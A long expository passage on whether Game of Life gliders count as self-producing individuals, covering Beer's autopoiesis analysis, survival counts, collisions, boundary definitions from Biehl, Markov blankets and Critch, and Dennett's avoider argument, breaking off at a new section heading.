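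Other patterns also qualify as autopoietic. In *Autopoiesis meets mechanistic computation*, Riegl and Thill (2024) wrote a program that finds bounded groups of on cells whose network of processes repeats, either in the same place or in a shifted one. They ran it on a logic gate made from a glider gun, an eater and streams of gliders, and it identified the gun, the eater and the glider as autopoietic. Any connected pattern that recurs with a clear boundary passes this test, so the autopoietic patterns are roughly the still lifes, oscillators and spaceships that Life enthusiasts had already catalogued.

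Beer accepts that simple autopoietic systems are common in Life and attributes this to the rule. Many different boards lead to the same successor, so the range of possible boards narrows and stable patterns form easily. In the physical world, making and maintaining such an organization takes far more work, so even the simplest one is much more complex. This explains why so many patterns qualify, but it also implies that an observer learns little from the label beyond the fact that a pattern in Life recurs. The construction adds a network, which differs from pattern to pattern and yields a separate set of survivable disturbances for each. Gaul has used the same method on automata with larger neighbourhoods and, in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata*, on continuous ones.

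### A membrane of empty space

The glider's boundary consists of off cells, as does empty space, but the boundary cells act like a membrane in two ways. The glider's on cells make the right transitions only if the cells around them are off, which is why Beer counts those off cells as part of the glider. The off cells also separate the on cells from everything else, so that over a single step no cell outside the glider's 22 can affect what happens to the five that are on.

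The glider's off cells are less like a membrane in how they form. A living cell makes the lipids in its membrane, but most of the glider's off cells would be off if the glider had never arrived, and 15 of its 22 processes only leave an off cell off. Between step 0 and step 1, the glider takes in four off cells that were outside it and leaves four of its own behind. It switched off only two of the cells that form its boundary at step 1. So the glider meets the second of Maturana and Varela's conditions, that the system produces its own boundary, in a much weaker sense than the first.

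Metabolism raises a similar difficulty. A biological cell dies without food, whereas a glider in empty space needs nothing and goes on forever. Beer concedes this and says that in a more realistic physics an autopoietic system would need a flow of energy and material. As a first step, Beer ran a version of Life in which an outside source holds certain cells on or off. Two patterns in it depend on this continuing support, unlike a glider. One is a still pattern that would normally collapse but survives as long as a single cell next to it is held on. The other is a block that follows a held cell that moves one place diagonally every fifth step.

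### Is a glider precarious?

Gaul observes that Maturana and Varela's original definition includes trivial networks whose processes do not really depend on one another. Beer and the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo addressed this in 2023 with the idea of precariousness. As Beer and colleagues apply it, an individual is precarious only if it emerges from an underlying material into which it can decay when it loses its integrity. A glider meets this condition. When a collision destroys it, the cells remain and still follow the rule, but the glider is gone. Its on cells also depend on one another, as the chain of productions shows.

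Bich and Arnellos, who criticize more abstract readings of the concept, argue in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis necessarily involves intrinsic instability as well as self-production, and they give weight to what a system is made of. Maturana held that only molecules could form an autopoietic system. The glider's on cells are unstable, since each would die without the others, but the glider as a whole is stable unless something hits it. An organism, by contrast, is in as much danger when left alone without supplies as when attacked.

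None of this refutes Beer, who uses the glider as a toy model and reserves the word "living" for autopoietic systems in the physical world. In the summary of a later talk, Beer says such models can sharpen intuitions about the concepts and probe their strengths and weaknesses. The glider model has made the weak boundary and the missing metabolism easy to see.

### Who decides when a glider has survived?

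If a glider defines itself, there should be a fact about when it stops existing. Beer counts gliders at two consecutive steps as the same individual if the later one lies entirely within the area that the earlier one could have affected. Life enthusiasts have built devices that appear to turn gliders around, but in every case Beer examined, the device destroys the arriving glider and creates a new one several steps later, so the glider that leaves is a different individual by this criterion.

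While an eater absorbs a glider, it loses its corner cell and for a few steps is not in its normal configuration. Krakovna and Kumar treat its recovery as a sign that the pattern is robust. Beer's rule is strict here too, and under it the eater ceases to exist each time it absorbs a glider, and a new one replaces it. Riegl and Thill's results fit either description, because their program found an eater before the impact and an eater afterwards, with a short run of processes in between that it could not assign to anything.

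Beer and colleagues admit that their result depends partly on the observer. They treat any disruption of the organization as death. If they allowed an individual to reassemble itself immediately after a disruption, the line between survival and destruction would move. Gaul goes further and says the choice of which configurations count as the same system is somewhat arbitrary, provided that the resulting network is closed. The network therefore doesn't entirely remove the need for a mask. Someone still has to choose which changes an individual may go through before the rule can determine which disturbances it survives.

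### Does a glider have cognition?

Maturana and Varela hold that an individual "knows" some condition of its surroundings if that condition changes the individual without destroying it. By this definition, every living thing is cognitive, even without a nervous system. Beer grants that this usage is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be a more neutral term than "cognitive domain".

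The argument for the stronger word is that the effect of each disturbance depends on the glider's make-up as well as its surroundings. The same ring of surrounding cells that moves a glider in its wedge form ahead by one phase destroys one in its rocket form. The glider also responds to millions of possible surroundings in only six survivable ways, and grouping surroundings by these responses would have no significance on a board without gliders. Beer takes this as a minimal case of an individual with its own perspective on its world.

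Some of that perspective belongs to the human observer. A glider cannot register which way it faces or whether it is left-handed or right-handed. Without those distinctions it has two states, wedge and rocket, and the six classes reduce to four. Black, brown and orange become one class because each turns a wedge into a rocket. An observer sees the glider reverse direction, but nothing in the glider's own state distinguishes a reversal from an ordinary step. A combination lock also responds to the same number differently depending on its state, and few people would call that cognition. If anything sets the glider apart from the lock, it is that the glider produces itself, so the case for cognition can be no stronger than the case for autopoiesis.

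In 2005 Di Paolo raised a different objection, that autopoiesis distinguishes only between surviving and disintegrating, whereas organisms can also do better or worse while they survive. A bacterium, for example, swims towards sugar well before it is in danger of starving. Di Paolo therefore argued that making sense of a world also requires adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself in relation to the limits of its own survival. Beer replied that survivable disturbances already differ in value for a glider because they leave it in different states. A glider in the wedge state can survive more kinds of surroundings than one in the rocket state, so a disturbance can leave the glider more or less vulnerable to the next one.

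This shows that an observer can rank a glider's situations, but not that the glider acts on the ranking. Beer and colleagues later pointed out that whether a glider is about to enter fatal surroundings depends partly on cells two layers away, which cannot affect it yet. Nor could the glider act on a warning, because the rule allows it no other next step once its surroundings are fatal. They present this as a difficulty for adaptivity, since it suggests that no individual can respond to the true limits of its own survival. It also supports Di Paolo's original complaint, because a glider cannot change its prospects the way a bacterium in thin sugar solution can by swimming somewhere better.

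Gaul applies the word "cognition" to all autopoietic systems but does not object to stricter uses, as long as the people who prefer them accept that behaviour and perspective are connected in the same way from cells to humans. This continuity is the substantive claim, and the glider supports it only in the simplest case.

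## How much disturbance can a glider survive?

In models of living systems, the modeller usually chooses the limit of survival, such as the osmotic pressure above which a simulated cell counts as dead. A glider's limits follow from its network of processes. Beer and colleagues used that network to count the surroundings in which a glider survives one more step. To their knowledge, nobody had derived such a limit for an emergent individual before.

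### One chance in 786

The count covers 78 cells: the glider's own 22, the ring of 24 around them, and a second ring of 32 around that. The second ring matters because a glider moves into part of the first ring, and the next states of those cells depend partly on the cells beyond them. Of the settings that have a glider in the middle, the glider persists in 183,360,743,800,832 and perishes in 143,876,619,822,432,256. The share in which it persists is

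183,360,743,800,832 / (183,360,743,800,832 + 143,876,619,822,432,256) ≈ 0.00127,

which is about 0.13%, or 1 in 786.

A glider cannot recover once it reaches the edge of its viable region, because that edge consists of exactly those settings in which the glider is gone at the next step. In models where the limit is chosen from outside, a system that reaches it can sometimes recover.

The figure is so low partly because the count weights every setting equally, as if each of the 56 surrounding cells were set by a coin toss. On average, half of them would be on, and Life boards are rarely that crowded for long. In Beer's simulations of random boards, the share of on cells typically fell to about 2.9%. If each of the 56 cells were independently on with that probability, all of them would be off about 19% of the time, and the glider would survive in all of those cases. Real debris is clumped,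 which leaves larger empty areas.

Cells beyond the first ring also affect survival. In the earlier brute-force search, these cells were all off, and a wedge survived 72,440 of the 16,777,216 possible rings (0.43%) and a rocket 22,496 (0.13%), for an average of 0.28%. Filling the second ring at random as well removes more than half of these survivals.

Surviving one step also doesn't mean a glider will last. When the 72,440 boards with a surviving wedge ran on undisturbed, only 4,458 still had their glider after the second step. Losses then slowed sharply, with 2,362 gliders lasting five steps and 2,241 of those lasting more than ten. Most losses happen early, before the nearby cells have died or the glider has moved away from them.

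A glider that falls apart and re-forms also counts as destroyed. Counting it as a survivor could only move settings from the second total to the first, but Beer and colleagues do not calculate how many would move. To do so, they would first have to decide how long the gap may last and how far away the new glider may appear. A longer gap also requires more than 78 cells, since with each extra step another ring of cells can affect the result.

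Loosening Beer's test of identity would soon make coincidences count as repairs. If the test were stretched from one step to ten, any glider that happened to form from debris up to ten cells away would count as the old one. Some surroundings split one glider into two, so the test would also need a way to determine which of them had survived.

### Gliders in a random soup

Random boards show how often gliders meet lethal surroundings in practice. Beer filled boards of 100 by 100 cells, with opposite edges joined, by turning each cell on with probability p. A glider at a given place needs five particular cells on and 17 off, and it can have any of 16 configurations, so the expected number of gliders per cell at the start is

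g₀(p) = 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷.

The maximum occurs when 5(1 − p) = 17p, which gives p = 5/22, or about 0.23. At that value the board is as dense as a glider, which has five of its 22 cells on. The formula then gives about 1.2 gliders per 10,000 cells, or roughly one per board.

Almost all of these chance gliders are gone after one step, and nearly all the gliders on the board at step 1 are new. More than 40 billion seven-by-seven arrangements produce a glider at the next step, and the great majority of them do not already contain one.

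For starting densities between 0.2 and 0.6, the number of gliders rises until about step 60 and then falls over several thousand steps. Beer separated this history into creation, persistence and destruction. At a starting density of p = 0.4, creation and destruction become almost equal after a brief initial period, and the population rises or falls depending on which is very slightly greater. The population lasts far longer than the first gliders did because new gliders replace those that collisions destroy.

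By step 5,000, gliders have vanished from most boards. They remain only in two narrow bands of starting density, close to the densities at which boards start to die out completely. Beer explains the bands as a compromise, because gliders form only in surroundings of medium density but last only in sparse ones.

Most gliders that survive the first step are unaffected by the disturbance. At low densities, nearly all of them meet black or gray disturbances, which have no effect. Above p = 0.45, the blue class, which moves a wedge ahead in its cycle, becomes the most common. The cognitive domain also includes three classes that turn a glider, but these are extremely rare in soups of any density.

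### One stray cell, one stray glider

A gentler test flips a single cell near a pattern on an otherwise empty board. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas applied it to the block, the glider and seven other common patterns. The block has 28 harmful flips, and the glider has 32 on average. The blinker and the tub, a four-cell still life, have the fewest at 25 each, and the pond, an eight-cell still life, has the most at 52. By this measure, the glider is not unusually delicate for a moving pattern.

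Of the block's 28 harmful flips, 16 leave an empty board. Ten of the blinker's 25 harmful flips leave a beehive. A single extra cell in a glider's surroundings either has no effect on the glider or destroys it, because changing its course or timing without destroying it requires two separate groups of on cells. Occasionally a flip produces another working pattern. One flip turns the lightweight spaceship into the middleweight, the next size up, and another turns the middleweight into the heavyweight.

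These counts use a looser idea of survival than Beer's. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas compare the pattern before the flip with what remains once the board settles, so a block that loses a cell and refills it counts as unchanged.

A stray glider does more damage than a stray cell. LifeWiki's *Collisions of a glider with common objects* lists every way a single glider can hit a number of small patterns. A still life doesn't change over time, so the result depends only on the glider's direction and diagonal. A glider from any given direction can hit a block along 12 diagonals. Six of these destroy both patterns, two shift the block a short distance, two produce four beehives, and two produce a seven-cell pattern that spreads widely before it settles.

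The blinker also has 12 possible collisions. Three leave nothing, one shifts the blinker, and one produces a disturbance that takes 2,602 steps to settle. No collision on either list leaves the target unchanged and in its original place.

The eater does slightly better. It has no symmetry, so the four directions have to be counted separately, which gives 56 collisions. It absorbs the glider and returns to its original form in exactly one of them. If a glider were equally likely to arrive along any of these diagonals, the eater would absorb it and recover less than 2% of the time. The eater is reliable in machines because their designers send gliders along the right diagonal.

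Collisions between two gliders can also have very different results. Life Lexicon, a dictionary of the game's terms, describes the kickback, in which two gliders meet and a single one leaves in the direction opposite to one of the originals. By Beer's criterion the glider that leaves is new, although it looks like one of the originals bouncing back. According to Life Lexicon, only one other two-glider collision leaves a single glider and nothing else. Another collision it describes leaves several blocks, a six-cell still life called a ship, and more gliders.

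With three gliders, the outcomes become hard to catalogue. *Enumerating Three-Glider Collisions*, a discussion on a forum for Life enthusiasts, reports that three gliders can build an enormous number of arrangements of two or three objects, and that people usually have to search separately for each one they want. Builders use this sensitivity to make patterns. LifeWiki's *Glider synthesis* shows eight gliders colliding to form the loafer, a small spaceship. If a glider arrives a single diagonal off course, a collision meant to build a pattern can wreck one instead.

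### How far damage spreads

Because of the speed of light, the area that a single changed cell can alter grows no faster than roughly the square of time. When a stream of gliders enters an open board, the damage grows roughly that fast for about ten steps. After that it grows almost in proportion to time, because many of the changes die out.

Researchers have disagreed since 1989 about whether there is a typical size at which damage stops. That year, in *Self-organized criticality in the 'Game of Life'*, Bak, Chen and Creutz argued that Life evolves on its own to a state in which disturbances of all sizes occur. The standard comparison is a sandpile, where one more grain may move nothing or start a slide down the whole slope. The sign of such a state is a power law, in which the frequency of disturbances falls as a fixed power of their size, with no size beyond which they suddenly become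 rare.

In *Cellular automata and self-organized criticality*, Creutz throws gliders onto a board until it settles into still lifes and oscillators of period two, then adds one more and measures how long the board takes to settle again. The results cover 25,000 of these disturbances, called avalanches, on a 512-by-512 board and 6,000 on a board twice as wide. They show a hint of a power law, but with fewer very long avalanches than it predicts. Creutz suggests that the boards may have been too small, and calls the evidence limited and the question controversial.

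Later work mostly contradicted the original claim. Reia and Kinouchi (2014), in *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse*, report that Bennett and Bourzutschky attributed the apparent power law to the limited size of the boards, and that several further studies found Life to be slightly subcritical. In a slightly subcritical system, disturbances can become very large, but beyond a certain scale they die out more often than they would under a power law. The claim still has supporters, and *Deterministic scale-invariant dynamics in a logistic Game-of-Life model* (2024) again reports a power law for boards disturbed at single cells.

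Reia and Kinouchi also offer a rough explanation of why activity loses by such a small margin. If every cell's neighbours were on independently with probability ρ, the density at the next step would be

28ρ³(1 − ρ)⁵(3 − ρ).

A busy board should hold steady at a density of 0.37 according to this formula, but real boards don't because empty patches open up and grow. The density at the border of a patch is about half that, and at that density the formula predicts that the share of off cells grows by a factor of about 1.006 per step. Empty space therefore spreads, but slowly enough for a disturbance to travel a long way first. The estimate ignores the shapes that the on cells form, so it supports the subcritical reading but doesn't prove it.

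A pattern meant to last on a large board would need to withstand more than the usual collision. Most disturbances stay small, but a few grow large enough to reach the pattern from far away.

### Why machines have so little repair

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) observes in *The Game of Life* that changing one cell will often make a Life structure dissolve, and asks what in the rule makes Life so different from the physics of our universe. Part of the answer is that the rule depends on the exact number of live neighbours, so one extra neighbour can change whether a cell lives or dies, and nothing in the rule restores a slightly altered pattern. Some other cellular automata have rules that correct random errors.

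Larger patterns are more vulnerable to random flips. Suppose every cell flips with a tiny probability ε at each step. A lone block has 28 cells where a flip would harm it, so it lasts 1/(28ε) steps on average. A machine that needs 1,000 well-separated blocks has 28,000 such cells, so it lasts only a thousandth as long unless it can replace the blocks it loses.

Replacing damaged parts is hard because the damage varies. A glider that strikes a block can leave nothing, a displaced block, four beehives or a spreading mess, and each needs a different clean-up. A machine would have to detect the fault, clear the wreckage and build the missing part, usually by sending gliders through the space where its own signals travel. The repair equipment could be hit as well. Designers also have little reason to solve this problem, since they normally run their machines on otherwise empty boards, where a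 deterministic rule produces no accidents.

Some machines rebuild a part they have used up. Greene (2005), in *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life*, describes a receiver for signals that travel at two thirds of the speed of light. An arriving signal destroys a small group of still lifes, and the reaction sends out five gliders. One removes a leftover block, and the other four collide to rebuild the group. The receiver is ready again after 2,175 steps. This is true reconstruction, but it follows a fixed plan for one expected kind of damage. A stray glider that hit a different part of the receiver would not trigger it.

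The closest thing to self-repair occurs in much smaller patterns. Life Lexicon's *Edge-repair spaceship* describes two small spaceships, found by David Bell in 1992, that can repair certain kinds of damage to one edge. They can touch another pattern, disturb or delete it, and recover. Enthusiasts did not recognize how useful this was until 1997. No published design for a large Life machine appears to repair damage that its builder did not plan for.

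## Where does a pattern end and its environment begin?

To say what a glider survives, one first has to tell it apart from the cells around it. Martin Biehl explains in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* why this can't be done by dividing the board into two interacting parts, glider and environment, and keeping that division for the whole run.

The attempt uses two Moore machines. A Moore machine has an internal state that determines its output, and its next state depends on its current state and its input. One machine represents the glider and the other the environment, and each receives the other's output as its input. If the pair behaved exactly like a Life board, every board would correspond to one glider state and one environment state, and the boundary would be the connection between the machines.

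One problem is that the machines exist for the whole run, while a glider may form from debris and be destroyed in a collision. The split would have to appear and disappear with it. The glider machine also cannot be a fixed patch of cells. After 16 steps the glider has moved four cells diagonally, and the 22 cells that Beer assigns to it include none of the original 22.

### One board, two states of the same glider

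A more flexible split would use a function that takes the board and returns the glider's state, wherever the glider is. Biehl uses a board with two gliders to show that no such function exists.

```
. # . . . . .
. . # . . . .
# # # . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . # . #
. . . . . # #
. . . . . # .
```

The upper glider is a wedge travelling down and to the right. Since 17 = 4 × 4 + 1, in 17 steps it will have moved four cells diagonally and advanced one more phase, to the rocket. It will then have the same form and position as the lower glider has now. The two travel in the same direction at the same speed and never touch.

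Suppose a function f takes a board and is meant to return the current state of the glider that started as a wedge in the upper position. A board with a wedge in the upper position and a rocket in the lower one can arise in two ways. If somebody has just set it up, the original glider is the upper one, and f should return a wedge. If the original glider was in the upper position 17 steps ago, with a second glider following 17 steps behind it, the original is now the lower one, and f should return a rocket. The function can't be right in both cases, because it returns only one value for each board.

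A rule such as "take the rearmost glider" would give an answer here, but it would switch to a different glider whenever a new one formed at the back. Someone who has the whole run can trace the glider from step to step. The argument therefore shows that the current board does not contain enough information to tell which glider is which, not that gliders lack boundaries.

Besides gliders, Biehl is interested in living organisms and AI systems, which also appear, move, grow and disappear within a larger world. Biehl argues that safety proofs about how they interact need a model that allows for this.

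### Drawn by the observer, or made by the pattern

The mask marks where a pattern replaces its context on the starting board. It is applied only once, so it avoids the problem of tracking the pattern over time. The mask does not move with a glider, we can't use it to tell whether the pattern is still there after a collision, and a glider that forms from debris has no mask. The mask is enough for asking whether a run reaches a target, because a target is a set of whole boards, but not for asking what happened to the glider.

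Beer's boundary moves with the glider, because the glider's network of processes determines at every step which cells, on or off, belong to it. Steinhart builds the glider from on cells alone, linked through time into what the paper calls a space-time worm. The two accounts differ when a stray cell turns on right beside the glider. For Beer, the glider is already gone, because one of its 17 off cells is on. The five on cells, which are all that Steinhart counts, still look intact at that step, and any damage appears only at the next one.

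The larger account also defines exactly when a glider is created or destroyed. For Beer and colleagues, a step from a setting without a glider in the middle to one with a glider is a creation, and the reverse is a destruction. But the construction is specific to gliders. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that Beer never gives a general rule for which structures count as individuals.

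### Patterns in space and time

Biehl himself proposes identifying a glider as a spatiotemporal pattern rather than looking for it on a single board. Such a pattern assigns values to any chosen cells at any chosen steps, so one pattern can cover a glider from its formation to its last collision.

Biehl argues that a definition of individuals should allow for three features of gliders: they consist of several parts, they occupy different cells over time, and they differ from one run to another. The third feature rules out treating an agent as a list of cells, even one that changes from step to step, because the list would be the same in every run. A glider that crosses some corner of the board in one run may be somewhere else in another, or may never form.

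Most spatiotemporal patterns are of no interest. Half a glider plus half of a distant block is one of them. To select the rest, Biehl proposes that every part of an individual should make every other part more probable. A monkey's leg makes the rest of a monkey much more likely to be nearby, but does very little for the chances of a piece of tree trunk. For a pattern O, one considers every way π of splitting it into parts b and takes the lowest score:

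ι(O) = minimum over π of log₂ [ P(O) / product of all P(b) ].

A pattern counts as an individual if ι(O) is positive.

For example, suppose a fair coin sets each cell of the starting board, and the pattern is a single birth. It consists of one cell's eight neighbours, with three particular neighbours on and the other five off, and the cell itself being on one step later. The neighbours have these values with probability 1/2⁸. The cell is then certain to be on at the next step, so the probability of the whole pattern, P(O), is also 1/2⁸.

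Now split off one of the three on neighbours, which is on with probability 1/2. The other seven have their values with probability 1/2⁷. Given those seven, the later cell is on with probability 3/4, because it is certain to be on if the missing neighbour was on, and otherwise it is on only if it was on already. The ratio is

(1/2⁸) / (1/2 × 1/2⁷ × 3/4) = 4/3,

which gives about 0.42 bits. No other split gives less, so the pattern passes with that score. If the pattern had also specified the centre cell's earlier state, it would have failed. Three on neighbours lead to an on cell whatever its earlier state, so splitting off that state gives a ratio of exactly 1 and a score of zero.

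The measure automatically excludes a cell that plays no part in the pattern. But it also counts the birth of a single cell as an individual, even if nothing about it lasts. Biehl does not expect every individual to be an agent, and notes that soap bubbles would also count as individuals.

Movement causes no difficulty, since a pattern may occupy different cells at each step. Biehl sees the main advantage in collisions. Earlier filters for cellular automata highlight gliders at each moment, but when two collide and one comes out, they don't show which glider it is. A measure on whole histories could score each candidate history, and a birth would be the first step of a history that passes. But several overlapping histories might all pass, and Biehl leaves open whether individuals may overlap.

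The evidence from Life is thin. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani used a four-by-four board with joined edges and looked at steps 8 to 10 of each run. They scored only the split that makes every cell its own part, and a good score on that split is necessary but not sufficient for passing overall. A blank board scored 4.9 and the highest-scoring run 85.4. In one run with a moving pattern, they searched for the best choice of 14 cells per step, and the chosen cells shifted along with the activity. When they moved the starting board down by one cell, the score for the original cells dropped from 54.4 to 39.8, and moving the chosen cells down by one restored it to 54.4. The restored score was guaranteed, because shifting everything on a board with joined edges changes nothing. They had hoped to recover familiar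 objects such as the blinker with its off cells, and they call the results inconclusive on tracking. Beer's glider spans five cells each way and would not fit on the board. Larger boards quickly require too much computation, since the number of states is 2 to the power of the number of cells.

### What a glider does, once someone has picked it out

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define action and perception for any given set of individuals, without specifying which patterns count as individuals. An individual acts at a given step if another individual could have occupied the same cells, in exactly the same surroundings, and differed from it one step later. In that case, no one could have predicted from the surroundings alone which of the two futures would follow.

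Gliders meet this condition. The two below fill the same 22 cells and differ only in the centre cell and the one beneath it.

```
. o o o .     . o o o .
. o # o o     . o # o o
o o o # o     o o # # o
o # # # o     o # o # o
o o o o o     o o o o o
```

On an empty board, the left glider travels down and to the right, and the right glider travels up and to the right, so each acts by the definition. This is a weak sense of "acts", since neither glider selects anything, and Biehl and Polani acknowledge that their account still lacks goal-directedness.

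For perception, they instead group the possible surroundings by their effect on the individual's next state, much as Beer did for the glider's cognitive domain. This grouping is unique only if two individuals with the same past can never both continue in the same run. The condition would fail, for example, if a disturbance turned one glider into two and both counted as continuations of the original. It therefore limits which sets of individuals one may choose but does not single out one set.

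### Markov blankets

Another approach uses Markov blankets to define boundaries. In a network of variables that influence one another, a variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, leave the rest with no further information about it. The blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) use the example of a house alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour phones when she hears it. The Markov blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. The surge is included because, if the alarm rang, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. Once all four are known, the phone call adds no information about movement.

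Having a Markov blanket cannot be what makes a glider an individual, because every patch of the board has one. In Life, the blanket of one cell at one step consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. The causes are the nine cells of its three-by-three block one step earlier, and the effects are the same nine cells one step later. The other causes are the remaining 24 cells of the surrounding five-by-five block at the present step. The blanket therefore has 9 + 9 + 24 = 42 members, whether the cell is in a glider or in empty space. Larger patches have blankets too. If independent coin tosses set the starting board, then once the state of a frame two cells wide is known at every step, the inside of any patch is statistically independent of the outside.

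Karl Friston and others give Markov blankets a central place in the free energy principle, a mathematical framework intended to cover everything that persists, including organisms and minds. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, conclude that any living system has one. Bruineberg and colleagues object that this treats a modelling tool as a physical thing. They call the original kind a "Pearl blanket", after Judea Pearl, and it is part of a model that helps someone reason. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary, and they argue that the mathematics alone cannot justify the step from one to the other. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that the two readings lie on a continuum. The objection is hard to escape in Life, because a cell's 42-cell blanket follows from the layout of the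 grid and is the same whatever pattern is on it.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found a problem inside the mathematics. The theory divides a noisy system into external, sensory, active and internal variables, and its literature uses two different conditions for a blanket:

- Influence: changes in the internal and active variables do not depend directly on the external ones, and changes in the external and sensory variables do not depend directly on the internal ones.
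- Statistics: in the system's long-run distribution, the internal and external variables are independent once the sensory and active ones are known.

They gave counterexamples showing that neither condition implies the other. They also disproved the original version of the lemma that the theory uses to claim that the inside of such a system appears to hold beliefs about the outside. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of the observations are correct but none undermines the principle. Even a repaired lemma would not carry over directly to Life. Life has no noise and its ash depends on the starting board, so it has no single long-run distribution.

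Defenders of Markov blankets now say that blankets are nearly everywhere. According to *On Bayesian mechanics*, in a very general class of random systems, the chance of finding a blanket approaches certainty as the systems get larger. That answers critics who doubted that blankets are common, but it also makes blankets less useful for picking out individuals.

Gliders pose another problem for Friston's method of finding blankets, which works from a record of which elements interact. Among drifting particles this record changes over time, so the blanket can follow an organism as it exchanges matter. Biehl and colleagues note that in a grid each cell always interacts with the same neighbours, so it is unclear how the method would follow anything that moves. Biehl adds that the method, like the filters, does not settle which glider comes out of a collision.

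*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding the boundary between an object and its environment. Beck and Ramstead concede that a Markov blanket indicates only a possible division of a system, and that most work in the field has assumed a blanket and held it fixed. Their algorithm labels every small element as inside, boundary or environment, lets the labels change over time, and selects the labelling that gives the simplest large-scale dynamics. In principle, it can handle objects that travel, appear and vanish. It correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, Newton's cradle and a simulated cell. The fuse is a promising case because the flame, like a glider, moves through material that stays put, but they did not test the algorithm on Life.

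### Critch's boundaries

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed a related scheme in 2022 under the name "boundaries". It divides the world into an inside (the "viscera"), an environment, and a boundary with two parts. The inside affects the environment through the active part, and the environment affects the inside through the passive part. Critch calls influence that bypasses the boundary a leak and measures it as information. The scheme therefore allows for imperfect boundaries, such as those of organisms and institutions.

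Over one step, a glider fits the idea fairly well, with its on cells as the inside and its off cells as the boundary. At the next step, different cells have to be the inside and the boundary. Biehl's two machines have the same four-part structure, so the example of the two gliders counts against any version that uses a fixed function to identify the parts from the board. A version that reassigned the parts at each step could follow the glider, but it would need a separate rule for reassigning them and for deciding when a boundary begins or ends.

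### Does the search need an interpreter?

Recent work on automated detection shows how much people rely on recognizing gliders by sight. *Gliders on Aperiodic Monotilings* (2026) reports searches for gliders on tilings that are built from a single shape and never repeat regularly. No shift maps such a tiling onto itself, so Beer's definition of a glider as the same cells at a shifted position does not apply. The search at first rewarded activity that reached the edge of a finite patch, which let through patterns that would have died a little further on. Candidates later had to reach the edge of patches with radii of 48, 96, 192 and 384 rings, without their peak population growing.

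One rule passed even that test although nothing in it travelled. It responded to the corners of a patch, where cells have fewer neighbours than those inside, whatever the size of the patch. People could see that the results were not gliders, so the criterion now includes a further filter, which rejects activity that appears farther from the starting cells than any influence could have spread.

A criterion free of such choices would have to use only the rule and the run. It would have to identify each individual's cells at every step, track the individual as it moved, and determine which individuals came out of a collision. It would also have to avoid trivial answers. Counting every spatiotemporal pattern as an individual requires no judgement, but it makes half a glider together with half a block as much an individual as a whole glider.

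Each proposal relies on something beyond Life's rule. Beer has to decide how much disruption ends a glider. Beck and Ramstead want their divisions to agree largely with human intuition. Biehl's measure looks the most neutral, but it depends on the probability assigned to each starting board, which the rule does not specify. If each cell has a 1/10 chance of starting on, instead of 1/2, the birth pattern's score falls from 0.42 bits to about 0.15, and the part that contributes least changes from one of the on neighbours to one of the off neighbours.

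Although someone has to choose a test, the result isn't arbitrary. Two people who agree to use Beer's test will also agree on whether a particular glider survived step 40. Their choice of test can be criticized too, since some tests pick out things whose behaviour one can predict and others pick out nothing useful. Biehl suggests judging a definition of agents by whether it can predict the conditions under which agents arise, or which simulated worlds will contain something that researchers find convincing, but expects neither check to be feasible soon. Both checks would compare the definition with agents that people already recognize, so they could correct an interpreter's judgement but not replace it.

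## Can anything be avoided in a deterministic world?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett already uses prediction as the test of a pattern, and he measures patterns by compression. You can always send someone a black-and-white picture by listing its dots one by one. If a shorter description exists, the picture contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has found it. A short description can still be useful if it gets some dots wrong. Two people can even both get rich betting on the next dot while using different patterns with different error rates.

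### Three ways to predict a Life board

Dennett distinguishes three "stances" towards a board. From the physical stance, you use the rule to work out the state of every cell. The predictions are perfect because nothing on the board is hidden, but nothing moves at this level, since cells only turn on and off. From the design stance, you rely on what gliders, eaters and other objects normally do. This is much quicker but a little risky, because stray debris can break them. From the intentional stance, you treat a pattern as an agent with beliefs and goals, and expect it to do whatever makes sense given them.

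Dennett's example of the intentional stance is an enormous Life pattern containing a computer that plays chess against itself. From the physical stance, predicting its next move would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who knows how the pattern encodes the game can just look for white's best move. That prediction fails if the program plays badly or debris hits the machine, but it takes far less work. In the same way, anyone can foresee that a person will duck a flying brick, though nobody could do so by tracing photons to the eye and signals through the nerves.

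Patterns in Life can be described as ducking or dodging only from the design or intentional stance, since no single cell avoids anything. By Dennett's test, avoidance is still real in Life if describing patterns as avoiders predicts their behavior with less computation than applying the rule would take.

### The argument from avoiders

In the second chapter of *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett uses this idea against the belief that determinism makes everything inevitable. He borrows the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's definition of determinism, which is that there is exactly one physically possible future at any instant. Life is deterministic in this sense. Yet people who want their Life patterns to last look for parts that swallow, deflect or move away from incoming objects, or that repair themselves after a hit. Dennett argues that "inevitable" means "unavoidable" and that these parts are avoiders.

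Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, lays the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders that avoid harms.
2. So there are harms that something avoids, even in a deterministic world.
3. If something avoids a harm, that harm was avoidable, or "evitable".
4. So not everything in those worlds is inevitable.
5. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

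Steps 1 and 3 are the premises. Step 1 requires a difference between avoiding a harm and merely not suffering it. It doesn't require avoiders to be good at avoiding harm, so it can still hold even though an eater rarely recovers from a glider that arrives at random.

### A block that dodges

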